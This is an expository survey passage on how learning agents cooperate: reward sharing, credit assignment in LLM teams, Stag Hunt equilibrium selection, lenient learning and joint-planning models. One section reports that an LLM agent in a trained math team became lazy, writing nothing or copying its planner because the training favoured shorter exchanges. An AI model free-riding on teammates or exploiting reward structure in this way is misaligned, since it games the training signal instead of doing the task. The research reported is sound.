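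If shared rewards make learning noisy, agents with their own rewards might sometimes work better as a team. Zhao and colleagues simulated groups of predators chasing prey in *Sharing Rewards Undermines Coordinated Hunting* (2022) and found that individually rewarded predators outperformed those that shared rewards, especially when the hunt was difficult, the group was large and acting carried a high penalty. Groups that shared rewards suffered from free-riding, and adding predators stopped improving their performance while the groups were still small.

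In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, whether predators learned to hunt together depended on both whether they shared the reward and how often a lone predator succeeded. Individual rewards can support teamwork when a predator can't catch prey alone, but they give it less reason to cooperate when it can.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo have looked for a middle way, in which agents share rewards within small teams. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, start from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give her partner a benefit *b*. Teammates share their rewards equally. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's average by (*b* − *c*)/2, while cooperating with anyone else costs *c*. If an agent must choose before it knows who its partner is, and ν is the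 chance of meeting a teammate, cooperating pays when

ν ≥ 2*c* / (*b* + *c*).

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the chance of meeting a teammate has to be at least 1/3 for cooperation to be worthwhile. In one experiment, 30 agents in five teams of six met a teammate about one time in five, so by the formula they should defect. The agents could see which team a partner belonged to. When the benefit was 2, they cooperated with teammates and defected on everyone else. When it was 5, they learned to cooperate with everyone. The formula can't explain why they cooperated with outsiders, since an agent would gain in any single encounter by defecting on one. They may have done so because one team's behavior affects what the other teams learn, which the formula leaves out.

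The same researchers also used a game called Cleanup, in which six agents pick apples for 1 point each. Apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. When the agents were split into either two teams of three or three teams of two, they collected more apples than when each agent kept its own rewards and, more surprisingly, more than when all six shared all their rewards.

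Credit assignment is a likely explanation. When all six agents share rewards equally, picking an apple raises an agent's own reward by only 1/6, and the apples picked by the other five add noise. In a team of two, picking an apple raises the agent's reward by 1/2, and only one other agent adds noise. Small teams therefore have a clearer learning signal but less common interest.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, turned this trade-off into a setting that the designer can adjust. Each agent's reward is

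ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its team's average) + ω × (everyone's average),

where the three weights add up to 1. Populations that gave some weight to personal or team goals earned over 30% more than populations in which every agent cared only about the overall average.

The best weights vary from task to task, and searching for them by hand is slow. In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) had agents learn the weights. Each agent had one policy for acting in Cleanup and another that changed its weights every 96 episodes. Six agents in three teams of two started out sharing all their rewards. They ended up with different weights from each other and earned 34.2% more than agents that kept sharing all their rewards.

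Agents that shared only with their teammate throughout still earned slightly more than this, but their earnings were less equal. When Tilbury and Radke gave new agents the learned weights and kept those weights fixed, the new agents earned the most, and their earnings were more equal than those of the purely team-focused agents. All the comparisons of weights in Cleanup involve six agents in one game, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

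### Training language models as a team

Credit is also hard to assign in teams of language models, because the single reward at the end may follow thousands of words from several agents. Developers often avoid the problem by training only the agent that plans the work and leaving its helpers unchanged. The makers of the model Kimi K2.5 did this, citing unclear credit and unstable training.

Other methods estimate how much each agent contributed. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, describes one that compares the results of teams with different members, and a second in which a language model reads the whole exchange and judges who contributed what. In a third, a language model writes the rule for assigning credit.

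*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent became lazy in a team of two trained to solve mathematics problems. One agent planned and monitored, and the other carried out the steps. Both received the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right. As training went on, the second agent increasingly wrote nothing or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its message from the model and checking how much the model's next step changed. The second agent's influence eventually fell almost to zero.

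They traced part of the problem to the training method, which divided the credit for each exchange by its number of turns. If a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange both ended in the right answer, each turn in the shorter one counted twice as much. Exchanges with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so training favored them. As a remedy, they removed the division, gave extra credit to messages that influenced later steps, and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

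| Size of base model | Single trained agent | Two agents with shared reward | Two agents with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.08% | 51.97% | 58.43% |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.05% | 57.24% | 62.49% |

With the shared reward alone, the team did worse than a single agent. Each of the remedy's three parts helped. On one benchmark, AMC23, the smaller model scored 62.5% with all three, 55% with the division restored, 52.5% without the credit for influence, and 57.5% without restarts.

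The difference reward has brought smaller and less even gains. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a thinker that writes out its reasoning and a solver that gives the answer. The thinker's reward was the team's score minus the solver's score when working alone. With one training algorithm, this beat the shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark for all four base models, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, it raised one model's accuracy from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%, though that benchmark is small enough that a few problems can produce large swings. Scoring the solver alone also took extra computation.

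Individual credit seems to matter more in larger teams, as one would expect if noise from teammates is the problem. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams on school mathematics problems. With nine agents, a contribution signal beat the shared reward, and learning was faster and remained stable at twice the learning rate. With three agents, they found no clear difference. In *COSAC* (2026), a team of four small models answered science questions. Individual credit gave the best results during training, but the final reward was not always higher than with a shared-reward method.

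### Nine agents and one reward

Zarov and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave every agent the same credit. In their system, a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same 120-billion-parameter model. They work in shared files and talk on a message board. The training algorithm adds up all the agents' rewards, compares the total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, and applies the resulting credit equally to everything the agents wrote.

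After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks, across a single agent and teams of different sizes, had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists available and 23.8% alone. Teams did not help much with coding, and on one coding benchmark the score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%.

Much of the teams' advantage came from doing more work. A single agent required to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, though it took around three times as long. The results therefore show that a team can learn when every agent gets the same reward, and that working in parallel saves time. They are weaker evidence that nine agents reason better than one.

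This success fits Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis. A shared reward is noisy but unbiased, so enough experience can average out the noise. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of training data, and they doubt that the method alone would scale to hundreds of agents.

The evidence on lazy agents is indirect, because the method never estimates what each agent contributes. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60%, and the share with at least one review of a colleague's work rose from 40% to 67%. But in software projects, the teams increasingly gave most of the building to one lead engineer, while the others tested and reviewed. That could be a sensible division of labor or a milder form of what Zhang and colleagues saw. Removing the reviewers and measuring how much quality drops would help distinguish the two.

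Zarov and colleagues also tested the model on games it hadn't been trained on. One was an eight-player Stag Hunt, in which the hunt succeeded only if at least six players joined. The share of agents choosing to hunt fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. Their written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff for not hunting, but it didn't become more selfish.

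Zarov and colleagues took agents that had learned to work together for a shared reward and had them play a game in which each had its own payoff and could contribute to a common pool. Contributions peaked at 81% of what the agents had, fell to 31%, and ended at about half. When the agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Learning to work together for a shared reward had not made the agents reliable partners in this game. However, Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on individual rewards, so the shared reward may not have caused the decline in contributions.

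## Which equilibrium do learning agents settle on?

When two agents learn to play the Stag Hunt, they usually end up either both hunting or both foraging. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the agents can end up foraging even though both would prefer to hunt together.

Convergence theorems often don't establish which equilibrium agents will reach, either. Chasparis (2025) notes in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* that an earlier guarantee for coordination games covers the whole set of Nash equilibria without specifying how often learning reaches each one. Similarly, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that the guarantee for policy-gradient methods covers only agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium. Predicting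 where the others end up requires knowing each equilibrium's basin of attraction.

### The belief at which hunting pays

Let *h* be the payoff from hunting together, *g* from hunting alone, *c* from foraging while the partner hunts, and *m* from foraging together. If an agent expects its partner to hunt with probability *p*, hunting is at least as good as foraging when

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*g* ≥ *pc* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

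Rearranging gives *p*(*h* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*m* − *g*). The left side is the gain from hunting if the partner hunts, and the right side is the loss from hunting alone, each multiplied by its probability. The two sides are equal at the threshold

*p*\* = (*m* − *g*) / ((*h* − *c*) + (*m* − *g*)).

With *h* = 2, *c* = *m* = 1 and *g* = −2, the threshold *p*\* is 0.75, as found earlier. The threshold depends on the payoffs when the agents choose different actions, even though they choose the same action in both equilibria. If the payoff for hunting alone were −8 instead of −2, the payoffs at both equilibria would stay the same, but *p*\* would rise to 0.9.

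Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this threshold to describe the basins. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, plays the best reply, and adjusts the belief after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above *p*\*, both agents hunt, and each grows more confident that the other will hunt. If both start below, both agents forage, and their beliefs keep falling. If one starts above and the other below, the first agent grows less confident while the second grows more confident. The outcome then depends on which belief crosses the threshold first, which depends on the details of the learning rule.

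### One agent that cares about its partner

Peysakhovich and Lerer then replace an agent's reward with

(1 − α) × (its own payoff) + α × (its partner's payoff).

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both payoffs equally, and one with α = 1 ignores its own payoff. The threshold becomes

*p*\* = ((*m* − *g*) − α(*c* − *g*)) / ((*h* − *c*) + (*m* − *g*)).

At α = 0.5 it is 0.375, the 3/8 found earlier. The agent now loses 2.5 instead of 1 if it abandons a hunting partner, because the partner's loss counts too. It loses 1.5 instead of 3 if it hunts alone, because the forager's payoff makes up for part of the loss.

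The table shows what this does to the basins if all starting beliefs are equally likely.

| Pair of agents | Certain to end up hunting | Depends on the learning rule | Certain to end up foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One selfish, one with α = 0.5 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Changing a single agent halves the region that is certain to end in foraging.

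Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a stronger result for every game in which *h* > *c* ≥ *m* > *g*. The basin of joint hunting grows as either agent becomes more prosocial, and at some level of α, one prosocial agent is enough to make joint hunting the only outcome learning settles on. That agent hunts regardless of what it expects its partner to do, and the partner learns to expect this and eventually hunts too.

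The level of α required is (*m* − *g*)/(*c* − *g*), which can be very high. In the example it is 1, so the agent must give its own payoff no weight. In Aumann's version of the game, where a forager gains from a partner who hunts, it is 7/8. An agent that weighs both payoffs equally is certain to hunt only if hunting alone doesn't lower the pair's total payoff. This is similar to the condition for shared rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

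The guarantee also holds only if the partner keeps learning. If the partner never adapts, the prosocial agent keeps hunting alone, and in a social dilemma its partner may exploit it.

### Where one prosocial agent was not enough

The experiments used α = 0.5, so the guarantee mostly did not apply. In the two-player Stag Hunt, selfish policy-gradient learners did badly when an agent lost a lot by hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed success.

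Results with five agents depended on who played with whom. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbors. When four agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When every agent was connected to every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. That makes sense because, with a threshold of 0.75, each selfish agent needs three of its four neighbors to hunt.

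Prosociality failed more completely in a *weak-link game*. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort minus their own effort. The best equilibrium has everyone at 5, but any equal level of effort is also an equilibrium. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier was high, they coordinated poorly. Suppose everyone is at 2 and one agent moves to 3. The lowest effort is still 2, so that agent's payoff falls and nobody else's rises. Prosociality therefore discourages an agent from dropping below 2 but doesn't reward it for being the first to go higher.

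Which equilibrium agents reach also depends on how easily they discover cooperation by chance. In one grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial helped, because agents moving at random often picked mature plants, and once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, having one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chased the nearest agent and usually reached it before the partner arrived, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away from the stag.

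### Identical rewards can still lead to a poor equilibrium

The Stag Hunt still has both its equilibria when the agents share every gain and loss. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) showed how learners with identical rewards can end up at a poor equilibrium. In their *climbing game*, agents A and B each have three actions and always get the same reward.

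| | A's first action | A's second action | A's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B's second action | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B's third action | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents take their first action. But early in training both are exploring, so each has a partner that acts almost at random. With a random partner, A's three actions earn on average about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, and B's earn −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. The first action therefore looks like B's worst option and A's second worst.

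Both agents drift towards their third actions, which earn a shared reward of 5. B can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to its second action, and A can raise it to 7 by doing the same. They stop there because the outcome worth 7 is a Nash equilibrium, and reaching 11 would require both to change at once. If A divides its choices between its first two actions, B's first action is its best reply only when A takes its own first action more than 73% of the time.

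Better credit assignment wouldn't solve this, because the averages are accurate for a partner that acts at random. Observing the partner's actions doesn't solve it either. Claus and Boutilier compared agents that track only their own actions with agents that also see their partner's actions and learn the value of every combination, and the two kinds performed about the same. An agent of the second kind may have learned that the first pair of actions is worth 11, but it still weights that value by how often it expects its partner to choose the other action in the pair.

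In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two combinations of actions are worth 10, a safe one is worth 2, and the agents are penalized if they aim for different 10s. With a partner who acts at random, aiming for a 10 looks better than playing safe only if the penalty is smaller than 8. With a penalty of 100, the agents almost always settle for 2. The pair found that the agents reached a 10 more often as the penalty shrank.

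### Optimistic and lenient learning

The trouble comes from averaging over a partner's mistakes, so one remedy is to give less weight to bad results. Claus and Boutilier proposed *optimistic* exploration, which favors actions that could lead to a high reward if the partner cooperates. In the simplest form of optimism, an agent values each action by the best reward it has ever produced. In the climbing game, A's actions are then worth 11, 7 and 6, and B's are worth 11, 7 and 5, so both choose their first action and get 11.

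This works only if the best reward is reliable. Suppose the outcome worth 5 instead pays 15 a third of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average is still 5, but an optimist values it at 15 and gives up the certain 11. Optimism also can't help the agents choose between the two 10s in the penalty game, because both look equally good.

*Lenient* learning is a more cautious version. The agent ignores many low rewards early in training, when its partner is still exploring, and fewer as training goes on. For example, it could try an action three times and learn only from the best result. Against a random partner in the climbing game, A's actions would then be worth about 6.6, 3.8 and 5.5 on average, and B's about 6.6, 5.4 and 3.5, so both agents would prefer their first action. With only two tries, A would still prefer its third action.

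A lenient agent is also less easily misled by lucky rewards, because it eventually takes low rewards into account. But the designer has to decide how quickly the agent should become strict. If it does so while its partner is still exploring, the original problem returns. If it stays lenient for too long, it keeps overvaluing unreliable actions.

### Anticipating what the partner will learn

An agent can also influence its partner's learning while remaining selfish. A *peer-aware* learner, like the LOLA agents that Stastny and colleagues tested, adjusts its updates to account for how they affect what its partner learns next. In the Stag Hunt, an agent that hunts stag more often teaches its partner that hunting stag is worthwhile.

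Shcherbinin and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG, a peer-aware method that can account for several future learning steps, in the Stag Hunt. They used 441 starting points, combining 21 initial probabilities of hunting the stag for each agent. Ordinary learners reached joint hunting from 27.0% of the starting points and peer-aware learners from 42.6%. The improvement came mostly from starting points near the edge of the region where ordinary learners reached joint hunting, and no starting point did worse. Giving the peer-aware correction more weight raised the share to as much as 62.8%.

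Meta-MAPG also accounts for how an agent's behavior affects its own future learning, so Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the two parts separately.

| Method | Joint hunting in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Anticipates only its own learning | 27% | 8% |
| Anticipates only its partner's learning | 42% | 32% |
| Anticipates both | 42% | 37% |

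The gain clearly comes from anticipating the partner. Even so, most runs of the full method still ended without cooperation in both games.

Shcherbinin and colleagues also prove a local result about the basins. If the correction points towards the good equilibrium from nearby policies, it enlarges the region from which learning is guaranteed to converge. They found that the correction did point that way across the Stag Hunt grid, but they did not measure the exact quantity in the theorem. The correction also moves the point where learning settles slightly away from the original equilibrium. They therefore suggest switching it off once the agents are inside the basin, so that the guarantee for ordinary learning applies.

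The evidence from neural networks is weak. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents that anticipated only their partner's learning averaged a score of 4.77 over 25 runs, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners. But the median run scored zero with every method, and a single run that scored 117 accounts for nearly all of that average. When the researchers switched off the correction for the partner's learning at a fixed time, the agents did not learn the task in any of the 25 runs.

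### Exploration can help or hurt

Learning agents have to try actions that don't currently look best, and this exploration also changes the basins. Suppose each agent in the Stag Hunt acts at random with probability *e* and otherwise does what it thinks best. A partner that prefers to hunt then hunts with probability 1 − *e*/2, so with a threshold of 0.75, hunting is no longer the best response once *e* exceeds 0.5. Foraging remains the best response to a partner that prefers to forage, however much the agents explore, because that partner never hunts more than half the time. If the threshold were 0.25, hunting would be the equilibrium that survived any amount of exploration. Random exploration moves behavior towards even odds, so it favors the risk-dominant equilibrium.

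Moderate exploration can help learning agents settle on cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 5. If either agent defects, the environment deteriorates and both earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5% chance of recovery at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and little exploration, the agents end up cooperating from about half of all starting policies and defecting from the rest. With moderate exploration, they end up cooperating from every starting policy that gives both actions some chance. With much more exploration, cooperation declines because exploration also weakens the preference for cooperating.

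The even-odds rule fits this result. When both agents cooperate or defect with equal probability, cooperating lowers an agent's immediate reward by 1, but the better chance of keeping the environment healthy adds about 1.1 in later rewards. Cooperation is therefore slightly better, and moderate exploration can move the agents away from defection.

Geng and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which agents randomize their actions is stable exactly when exploration is strong enough to outweigh the growth of small deviations. The growth of the cooperative basin, the set of starting points from which agents learn to cooperate, is a numerical result for this particular game.

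Exploration had the opposite effect in a much larger group. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbors. All 900 used the same neural network, a common way to reduce the training data needed. Each agent saw only what it and its neighbors had done in the previous step. The more the agents explored during training, the less they cooperated afterwards, especially when the payoffs strongly favored defection. Learning remained stable, but the network settled on almost equal value estimates for cooperating and defecting.

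Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation at higher exploration levels to the shared network, which learns from every agent's changing behavior at once but has no input for training progress. When they gave it inputs for both training progress and the current exploration level, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Either input alone helped only at some exploration levels.

Their other remedy is less convincing. They divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, which partly restored the agents' ability to sustain cooperation at high levels of exploration. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with. They marked collapse at 15% cooperation for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network.

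Exploration may also have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Neighbors that act at random don't respond to defection, so an agent loses less future reward by defecting. This could reduce cooperation even if the network worked properly, but the added signals helped, which suggests that the network was at least part of the problem.

### Safer agents may settle for less

Risk aversion makes cooperation harder to reach in the Stag Hunt, though a designer who worries about unreliable partners might build it into agents. Suppose an agent values each action at its average payoff minus a quarter of its standard deviation. Foraging always pays 1, so its value doesn't change. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting pays 4*p* − 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it loses value whenever the partner is unpredictable. The value of *p* above which hunting is the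 better choice rises from 0.75 to about 0.84.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, derive this effect for Stag Hunts in general, using an approximation for the spread of returns. They argue that an agent should apply its caution to its learning updates instead of its payoffs. Their method keeps a running estimate of how often the partner hunts. When the partner is hard to predict, the agent learns less from hunting but as much as before from foraging. A few failed hunts are then less likely to make it stop hunting permanently.

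They present a theorem that this lowers the threshold in any symmetric coordination game, but the effect depends on the agent's *baseline*, the recent average reward it compares each new result with. Suppose the method makes the agent learn 16% less from hunting. If the agent has recently averaged 1.8, more than the 1 it could get by foraging, the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.71. If it has averaged only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.77, because the agent now also learns less from successful hunts. The method should therefore help agents sustain cooperation that is already going well, but it may not help them start cooperating.

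The experiments don't settle whether the method works. In one, agents with reduced updates hunted more than 92% of the time despite a noisy partner, while agents with amplified updates hunted about 10% of the time. The partner chose at random and did not learn, so the result doesn't show that two learners would reach joint hunting. In another experiment, settings that should also reduce the updates did worst, and cooperation fell to about half under heavy noise. Ganguly and colleagues call positive values of the setting risk-seeking in the first experiment and risk-averse in the second, so it is unclear which version of the method failed.

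Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, measured the trade-off between payoff and robustness more directly. Their agents are risk-averse and choose somewhat randomly, favoring better actions. Under the paper's assumptions, this gives each stage of the game a single equilibrium, and small errors in the estimated payoffs change the agents' behavior only slightly. Choosing among Nash equilibria lacks this stability. If two ways of matching have payoffs of 1 and 0.99, a tiny error in the estimates can reverse which one looks better. The proof guarantees that the agents behave consistently but does not guarantee that they reach the best outcome.

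In a Stag Hunt played on a grid, the most risk-averse teams settled on hunting hare, the safe choice, and earned about 20. The least risk-averse teams hunted stag and earned about 60. The payoffs were 4 each for a joint stag hunt, 2 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone, so *p*\* was exactly 0.5. Because the two choices were so evenly balanced, even mild risk aversion could lead the agents to hunt hare.

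Gonzales and colleagues then made one partner take a fixed action some of the time. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost a large share of theirs. But the researchers reported each team's return relative to its own undisturbed score. A stag-hunting team could lose half of its score of 60 and still earn more than a hare-hunting team that lost nothing. The hare hunters are clearly more predictable, but they are better only if partners fail often enough to erase the stag hunters' lead.

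Robustness did not always reduce returns this much. In Overcooked, risk-averse agents earned about as much as risk-neutral ones when they played with the partners they had trained with. When a partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. Part of the reason may be that Overcooked has no equivalent of hunting hare, since even a cautious agent has to cook to earn the main reward, which both agents get by delivering soup.

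## Can agents be built to plan as one group?

Agents that learn separately can settle on a poor equilibrium even when they share every reward. A designer can instead have each agent work out what a single planner in charge of the whole group would do, and then carry out its own part.

AI researchers first tried to define this kind of teamwork in logic. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules without doing anything together, whereas a convoy seems to act like one agent with goals of its own. Cohen and Levesque attribute the difference to mental states that the convoy's drivers share. One of these is a joint goal. A member who finds that the group has reached this goal, or never will, has to tell the others rather than quietly drop it. Telling them takes effort but protects the group against misunderstandings.

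Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans model (1996) starts from each member's intentions about what the group should do and commits the members to agreeing on a plan. These early models don't use probabilities, so they can't represent an agent that is 80% sure of what its partner intends.

### One plan for two players

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, added the probabilities. Their agents move around a grid and can plan in a cooperative or a competitive mode. In the cooperative mode, an agent takes three steps:

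1. It imagines a group agent that wants to maximize *k* × (player 1's payoff) + (1 − *k*) × (player 2's payoff). Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take the idea of a group agent partly from Sugden. When *k* is 0.5, the goal is the average payoff.
2. It works out how good each pair of moves is for the group agent, as if one mind controlled both players. This gives a *joint policy*, which assigns a probability to every pair of moves and favors the best ones.
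3. It adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given move of its own. The totals are its own policy.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the probability of each pair of actions proportional to *e* raised to four times the pair's value. In Hi-Lo, the probability that both players choose high is about 98%, so each player picks high about 98% of the time without predicting what the other will do. Apart from the small chance of error, this reasoning is the same as the team reasoner's argument in Gold and Sugden's schema.

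Ties between equally good joint actions are harder to handle. Suppose the two robots that meet in a corridor get a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The joint policy gives each of these two outcomes a probability of about 49%. But the third step leaves each robot equally likely to go left or right, so when they choose separately, they fail to match half the time.

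Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let their agents break such ties by learning from earlier rounds. Pairs of moves that the agents have made before become more attractive, so a lucky match can turn into a convention. The agents can also learn *k*. In one of the grid games, one player has to walk around the other and earns 7, while the player who waits earns 9, so the average is 8 whoever walks. After each round, the agents infer which value of *k* best explains their moves. If player 1 walked around, they infer a value below 0.5, which makes player 1 more likely to walk around again. At *k* = 0.4, for example, the group agent values a repeat at 8.2 and a swap at 7.8. The pair gets a stable routine, but a player who always refuses to walk around can collect the 9 every time.

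In the competitive mode, an agent maximizes its own payoff, assuming that its partner is heading for the partner's own goal and ignoring everyone else. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to judge which mode its partner was in. Success in a coordination game is weak evidence of cooperation, because two competitive players can succeed by luck. It is stronger evidence in a social dilemma, where both players reach their goals only if both are cooperating. The agent can then act on this inference, for example by cooperating only with cooperators. A player can use this method to estimate Bacharach's *w*, the probability that her partner thinks as "we".

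About 50 pairs of people played each of four grid games for 30 rounds. The model used each pair's earlier rounds to predict whether both players would reach their goals in the next one. Its predictions correlated with the pairs' rates of cooperation at 0.96 or 0.97 in every game. When the researchers removed either kind of planning from the model, the correlation was at most 0.91 in the two coordination games and at most 0.45 in the two social dilemmas. This drop is better evidence that people switch between the two kinds of planning than the high correlations are, because a model given each pair's history should do fairly well anyway.

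Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games*, compared joint planning with best replies more directly. Two players start at opposite ends of a hallway three squares wide, each standing on the other's goal, and have to pass each other on different rows. Suppose one has just used the center row and the other the top. If the player who used the center expects her partner to use the top again, the center and the bottom are equally good replies. If her partner expects her to use the center again, the top and the bottom are equally good. If both pick at random, they repeat the successful pass only a quarter of the time and collide at the bottom just as often.

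Agents that look for a norm the pair might be following stick to the rows that worked. People did too, changing rows in only 14% of rounds, close to the norm-learning model and far below the best-reply model. Their number of collisions fell between those of the two models. The low rate of switching is evidence that people don't choose at random between equally good replies. They could still be reasoning individually, because a player who kept her old row whenever two rows were equally good would also rarely switch.

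### Who chops the tomato?

Larger tasks also require the group to decide who does what. *Too Many Cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces Bayesian Delegation for agents that cook together in small grid kitchens modeled on Overcooked. The agents share a reward, but they can't communicate and never train together. To make a salad, they have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put both on a plate and deliver it. They can do some of these jobs in different orders.

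Each agent keeps a probability for every possible *allocation* of agents to jobs. Two agents and two jobs allow four allocations, including the two in which both agents work on the same job. An agent first favors allocations that the group could finish quickly. As it watches everyone move, it raises the probability of allocations that would explain the moves. It then adopts the most probable allocation and does its assigned job. If it works on the job alone, it plans around the other agents. If it shares the job, it simulates a central planner that controls everyone on that job, and makes the move the planner would give it.

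In these updates, each agent uses only what an outside observer could see and ignores its private knowledge of what it meant to do. Wang and colleagues cite Sugden and Bacharach for this approach. The agents can arrive at the same allocation more easily because they all work from the same evidence.

The table shows the average number of steps to finish a recipe across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. Runs stopped at 100 steps.

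| Type of agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| The same, but never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| The same, but starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Does whatever job it can finish fastest | 71.1 | 75.9 |

Inferring each other's intentions saved only about two steps with two agents, but about seven with three. With two agents, most of the advantage came from a good first guess and from being able to share a job, which is essential when a counter divides the kitchen and the cooks have to pass ingredients across it.

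The method scales poorly, because each agent has to work out a policy for every other agent as well as for itself. With three jobs, the number of possible allocations also grows from 27 for three agents to 59,049 for ten. An agent can't tell when it has finished its part of a shared job, either. After passing the lettuce across the counter, it stays on that job when it could be fetching a plate, until its partner has chopped the lettuce.

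### An imagined "we"

The cooks can work on several jobs at once, but hunters who chase different animals may catch nothing. In *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022) studied how a group sticks to one target when several look equally good. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that people who act together are jointly committed to a goal "as a body", so no member can cancel the commitment alone. In their model, "we" is a single agent that controls all the hunters, but it exists only in each hunter's imagination. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) points out that each member may therefore imagine a slightly different "we".

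In the hunting task, every hunter repeats five steps:

1. **Sample a goal.** The hunter has a probability for each stag being the one "we" are after. It draws one stag at random using these probabilities.
2. **Plan the joint action.** It works out how "we" should chase that stag, which gives a move for every hunter.
3. **Act.** It makes its own move from that plan.
4. **Observe.** It sees the moves that all the hunters made, including its own.
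5. **Update.** It multiplies the old probability of each stag by the probability of the observed moves if "we" were chasing that stag, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there is one stag to the left and one to the right, and three hunters start out thinking each is equally likely to be the target. A hunter chasing the left stag steps left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, and a hunter chasing the right stag does the reverse. Red and Green happen to sample the left stag and step left, while Blue samples the right stag and steps right.

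If "we" were after the left stag, the probability of these three moves would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If "we" were after the right stag, it would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The starting probabilities are equal, so the new probability of the left stag is

0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

All three hunters reach this number, including Blue, who was going the other way. Each now samples the left stag 80% of the time. If all three step left on the next turn, the probability rises above 99%.

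The random sampling also gets the group out of a deadlock. If two hunters step in opposite directions, their moves fit both stags equally well, so the probabilities stay at one half. The hunters then sample again, and once both happen to step the same way, the probability of the stag in that direction jumps to about 94%. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* presented the first version of the model, which was built to show agents converging on a joint intention from a random start.

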